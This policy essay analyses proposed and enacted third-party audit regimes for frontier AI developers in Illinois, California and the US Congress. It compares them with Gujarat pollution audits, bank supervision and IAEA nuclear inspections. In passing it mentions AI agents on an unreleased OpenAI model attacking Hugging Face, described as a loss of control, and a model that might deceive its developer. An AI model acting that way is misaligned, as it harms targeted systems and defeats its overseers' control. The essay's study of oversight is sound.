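Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must then hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's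 summary. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

An audit of this kind checks whether a company has kept its promises, but the company writes most of them. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test every model for help with biological weapons and hold back any model that helps novices complete more than 40% of the steps. The auditor should notice if the developer skipped the test for one model, but a developer that ran every test could pass even if 40% was a dangerously high limit. METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research in May differed from such an audit because METR did not accuse the company of breaking its own rules.

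The November assessments at OpenAI don't cover whether the company keeps its safety commitments, so a compliance audit would still fill a gap. Illinois will require the largest developers to let an outside party check whether they keep theirs.

The auditor's independence is less certain. The developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year. The rule on financial interests clearly excludes a shareholder, but it may not exclude a firm like Accenture, which makes money by helping clients use the developer's models.

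The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion. Developers will probably worry more about publishing a bad audit.

California has meanwhile started to set standards for AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for approving independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models and systems. The California State Senate says these organisations will have to show expertise and use credible methods. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

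A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the legislation described verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. AI safety groups supported that version and technology trade associations opposed it.

Neither law makes a developer hire anyone. But a regulator that later wanted to require audits would already have a list of vetted auditors. MLex (2026) expects further rules to build on the two laws.

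### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and a deeper assessment of the very largest developers. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill.

| | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: deeper assessment | Anthropic's draft |
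|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Under Anthropic's June framework, those earning over $500 million a year from AI or spending over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who can evaluate | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
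| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | The developer | Not reported |
| What it must see | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | The same, including evidence on internal use | Not reported |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time | The Commerce Department, at least for imminent risks |
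| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not reported |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary | Only if a federal judge agrees |

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, an organisation seeking an evaluator's licence would submit its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping its methods up to date. To grant the licence, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence if the evaluator lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the evaluator could keep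 its licence if it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give it a strong reason to report problems.

A licensed evaluator would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not press for a gentler version first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge whether the plan was enough.

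The public would get a redacted version. If certain officials considered a redaction too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary could read the original if necessary and would rule within 30 days. This is close to the neutral arbiter that current contracts lack, although the bill gives the evaluator no right to ask for a ruling.

The standard itself would be much harder to apply. The evaluator would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10% the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. No evaluator can currently tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk with much confidence, so two competent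 teams could easily reach opposite verdicts.

The bill's definition of a frontier model could also become outdated. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold could then build a dangerous model without being covered by the law.

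An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary, not the evaluator, could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

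The power over internal use matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. That incident would probably not have met the threshold for an emergency order, but it would have counted as a loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

Anthropic's draft gives the government less power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay registered evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department would need a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law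 & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an interest in requiring a judge's approval, since a government order in June led it to suspend its two best models. Judicial approval would also protect other developers from an official who acted on poor evidence or for political reasons. Courts can act within days in an emergency, so the delay might be short. The bigger difficulty is that the judge might have no way to assess Commerce's technical evidence.

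Both bills could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, and so would the FRONTIER Act as introduced. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

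An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testing would avoid commercial conflicts of interest, but the department would need the expertise that private evaluators now have.

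### Should the duty wait for standards?

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The association's members would benefit from delay, but METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wants more outside scrutiny, had also worried that talk of auditing was premature. If auditors have no reliable way to judge whether a model is safe, they may concentrate on things that are easy to check, such as whether the company held the right meetings, and the public might then trust a certificate that is weak evidence of safety.

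The opposing argument is that evaluators need access because they develop standards by doing evaluations. If lawmakers wait until the methods are ready, developers will decide how quickly the methods improve. Evaluators did write the AEF-1 standard without a law requiring it, but it covers the conditions under which they work and does not define an acceptable level of risk.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that licensing would create a competitive market. Evaluators would build track records, developers would avoid slow or incompetent ones, and the government would revoke the licences of those that did biased or shoddy work. Such a market would probably produce more evaluators, but not necessarily stricter ones. A developer that wants a quick, cheap assessment may also want an undemanding one, and officials might not notice that an evaluator was too lenient until something had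 gone wrong. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at the same debate that lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

The shortage of evaluators may be less serious than it sounds. Apollo plans to use six people for four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months. If five very large developers each needed two such assessments a year, the total would be 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time. A complete assessment would cover much more than Apollo's questions, but even if it took five times as much work, the country would need only about 100 people. Finding them would still be difficult, because developers can offer the same specialists much higher pay.

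Laws can require compliance audits now, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether managers acted on the results, mostly takes access, technical staff and ordinary care. Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare, which seems long enough. Methods for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate are much less settled, and making an evaluator's verdict legally binding now would give weak methods too much authority. A law could still require developers to give evaluators access and let them publish their reasoning, including how uncertain they are.

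The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this order. Compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law. The deeper assessments would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an evaluator with capacity for the work. That avoids forcing developers to hire evaluators who don't exist, but if the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the requirement would never take effect. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which a government team would do the assessments itself.

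## What do older inspection systems show?

Factories, banks and nuclear sites have had outside inspectors for decades, and inspection has failed in several ways. Lawmakers who want to require AI audits can learn from these failures, although inspectors in those industries usually have stronger legal powers than AI evaluators and know better what they are measuring.

### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

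The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as frontier developers will under the Illinois law.

The system worked badly despite sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state pollution board could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than the required measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

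Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

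Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. This made faking risky, because an auditor who faked ten readings had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

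Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For example, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boilers, while repeat checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful about the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The old system's problem was therefore mainly its incentives, rather than a shortage of honest firms.

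The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). Most of the drop came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for extreme violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That figure is easier to understand, but it obscures the weak result for air.

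### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks, because every plant under the new rules got all three together. The fee was also nearly double the usual price. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonus helped, but all the auditors became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

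Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The results are therefore good evidence for the whole package, but nobody there tested a central fund by itself, which is what some proposals for funding AI evaluators amount to. Those proposals would need a second team to repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. If the developer kept the saved checkpoint available, this would be easier in one respect than in Gujarat, because a checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions can change in ten days.

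The bigger obstacle is that most of the important judgments about AI, unlike dust readings, are not numbers with legal limits. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is adequate without either being dishonest, and a bonus for accuracy on such questions would mostly reward guessing what the checkers will say. Repeat checks would work better for measurements such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes.

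Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, and each visit took about a day. An AI evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. The researchers suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year in other industries where they need time to learn a client's books.

More frequent inspections seem to be a poor substitute for better incentives. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the research, summarises a related study in which extra inspections improved compliance only modestly. They were also expensive, because officials had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

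Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors have any choice, and factories now pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate the audits have been since. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued national rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also bar auditors who are siblings, parents or children of a project's owner. The checklist in the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard is less explicit about family ties.

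### Resident bank examiners

When Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, it compared the arrangement to bank supervision, according to Infobae. Regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Under the U.S. Code, examiners of national banks may investigate all of a bank's affairs and put people under oath. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates these banks, decides how often to examine each one. A provision reproduced by the Federal Reserve lets the Comptroller publish a bank's examination report, after 90 days' notice, if the bank hasn't complied with the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. A bad rating can also restrict a bank's mergers and its payments to shareholders. METR, which Anthropic chose, can't compel anyone at the company to answer.

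METR has one advantage over bank supervisors, because it can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. Supervisors normally keep a bank's rating secret, so the public has to trust them to act on it and may not notice if they fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The Fed's examiners had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

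### Does closeness inform examiners or soften them?

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Its model predicted each bank's rating from its previous ratings, its finances and market data. The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers treated the rest as a sign of what examiners had learned privately or judged for themselves.

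Ratings departed further from the prediction when examiners visited the bank. The average difference was only 0.027 of a grade, about 12% of the typical departure, and came mainly from privately held banks. Examiners based more than 50 miles away stayed closer to the prediction. This suggests that examiners learn most from visits when little public information is available. That is a good argument for embedding evaluators in AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less about their risks than a listed bank has to.

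But a departure from the prediction isn't always an improvement. An examiner might give an unexpectedly good rating because the bank's files were reassuring or its managers were friendly. Unexpectedly lenient ratings were followed by more bad loans, so at least some of the leniency was probably a mistake. The study also covers on-site examinations in general, not examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), whom Beyhaghi and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence that distance is harmful. They found that banks took more risk after supervisory offices closed and their examiners had to travel further.

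The best-known evidence of softening comes from the New York Federal Reserve, which supervised several of the banks at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* concluded that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and had therefore been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Staff were also reluctant to disagree with their superiors. One employee reported seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. (Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public.)

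Beim relied on interviews, which can't show how common the deference was. But the New York Fed had little reason to exaggerate its own failings, and the finding suggests that legal power may not be enough to stop AI evaluators from deferring to developers. The Fed's supervisors didn't need the banks to invite them back, but examiners depend on a bank's staff every day for explanations and documents, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. An embedded evaluator would have the same reason even if a law guaranteed its access.

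### What rotation can and can't do

Rotating inspectors is the usual remedy, and it can also expose leniency that would otherwise go unnoticed. Some American banks have state and federal supervisors who take turns on a preset schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that the federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as the state ones. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Because the schedule was fixed, banks could not choose the gentler supervisor in a bad year, so the difference probably came from the supervisors, not the banks.

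AI developers could use the same method by having two evaluators alternate on a fixed schedule. If one repeatedly found serious problems and the other didn't, readers would know to ask why. But it might take years to collect enough reviews to show such a pattern, and the models would change during that time.

Rotating individuals within one organisation is more common. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American bank regulator, rotates the examiners who lead its inspections. But the GAO, which audits government agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FDIC's protections against capture. In 2024 it found that certain case managers, who also have a say in supervisory decisions, did not have to rotate. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that several examiners described managers overruling their assessments without consulting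 them or giving adequate support. In June 2026 the GAO was still asking the FDIC to rotate these case managers, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026).

The FDIC has questioned whether further controls are worth the cost. In response to an earlier review, it said that neither it nor the GAO had found any evidence of capture over four years, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*. The point about cost is fair, but the lack of evidence is weak reassurance because capture mostly consists of findings that examiners never made. The earlier review also suggested a cheaper protection, which was to identify departing examiners who were going to work for banks so that the FDIC could recheck their recent work. AI evaluators could do the same immediately, without keeping anyone from taking a job.

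Rotating examiners requires a large enough staff. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, puts the number of full-time examiners in the dozens at regional banks and in the hundreds at the largest. Those figures are anecdotal and come from a group that thinks banks face too many examinations, but METR's team of six is far smaller. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the comparison with bank examiners therefore works against Anthropic. METR has a narrower job than examining every part of a bank, so it doesn't need hundreds of people. But if it replaced two of the six each year, the team would lose a third of its experience with Anthropic's systems each time.

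### Consent in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most countries have accepted its inspections by treaty, but they keep some control over who inspects them and what the inspectors see. This makes IAEA inspections the closest precedent for the consent that AI developers give to outside teams.

When the IAEA's head proposes an inspector, the country has 30 days to say whether it accepts. Under the IAEA's published rules, the country can also object at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its Board of Governors, which represents member states. The IAEA's Statute also allows a country's officials to accompany the inspectors, provided this doesn't delay or impede them. These officials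 are much like the observers that AI developers have considered.

Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places where the country has declared no nuclear material. Article 7 lets a country ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, meet safety requirements, or avoid spreading knowledge that would help someone build a bomb. For example, the country might cover a machine or keep inspectors out of one room. But the agency must still be able to do what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden there. If the country can't provide access to certain places, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way.

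AI contracts could include that last duty. For example, if OpenAI withheld a training dataset from Apollo Research to protect intellectual property, a managed-access clause could require OpenAI to run Apollo's searches on the data and let Apollo inspect a random sample of the results. OpenAI would keep most of the dataset secret, and Apollo could still test its claim about what training had rewarded.

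### What happens when a country obstructs inspectors

Iran has shown how much a country can obstruct inspections while using its formal rights. According to the Associated Press (2010), it barred 38 inspectors in 2007, apparently in retaliation for United Nations sanctions, and two more in 2010, whom it accused of misreporting what they saw. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rejected the accusation. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several others, removing about a third of the agency's most experienced core inspectors for the country. The IAEA acknowledged that this was "formally permitted", according to Nuclear Engineering International. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that the agency's Board took no action at its next meeting.

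OpenAI similarly approves each member of Transluce's embedded team. The nuclear rules suggest two improvements. Repeated refusals should go to someone above the people who made them. The developer should also have to accept a replacement with comparable experience. A similar requirement would have helped in Iran, where the agency lost people with rare knowledge of enrichment.

Iran has also used secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence, saying that answers about possible weapons work would expose conventional military secrets. The agency proposed several ways to protect those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). An offer of managed access can therefore help test whether secrecy is the real reason for a refusal. If a developer rejects every reasonable way of protecting a secret, outsiders can start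 to doubt that it is.

In serious cases, the Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board reported Iran in February 2006. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily and stopped that same month, according to dates given by the IAEA (2025). Inspectors therefore lost some of the access they already had. An AI regulator would similarly risk losing any access that a developer granted voluntarily, which is a reason to put the most important access into law before a dispute begins.

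The process is also slow. In June 2020 the agency complained that Iran had kept it out of two sites for more than four months, the energy newsletter MEES reported. Inspectors got in later that summer and still found traces of uranium at both, because nuclear material can leave evidence for years. A four-month delay could ruin an AI investigation. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026, and a developer can delete logs or retire a model in an afternoon. AI contracts would need deadlines measured in days and a duty to preserve records during a dispute.

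Nuclear inspectors also have a defined threshold for what they need to detect. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much in time. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a model that might deceive its developer. Without one, a developer and an evaluator can argue indefinitely about whether the evaluator needs to see a particular document.

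Countries can also leave the system, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most inspections take place, requires them to give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain their reasons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so the rule doesn't stop a determined government. But other governments knew that North Korea had left and could respond, whereas the terms of METR's 2026 pilot let AI developers leave without announcing it.
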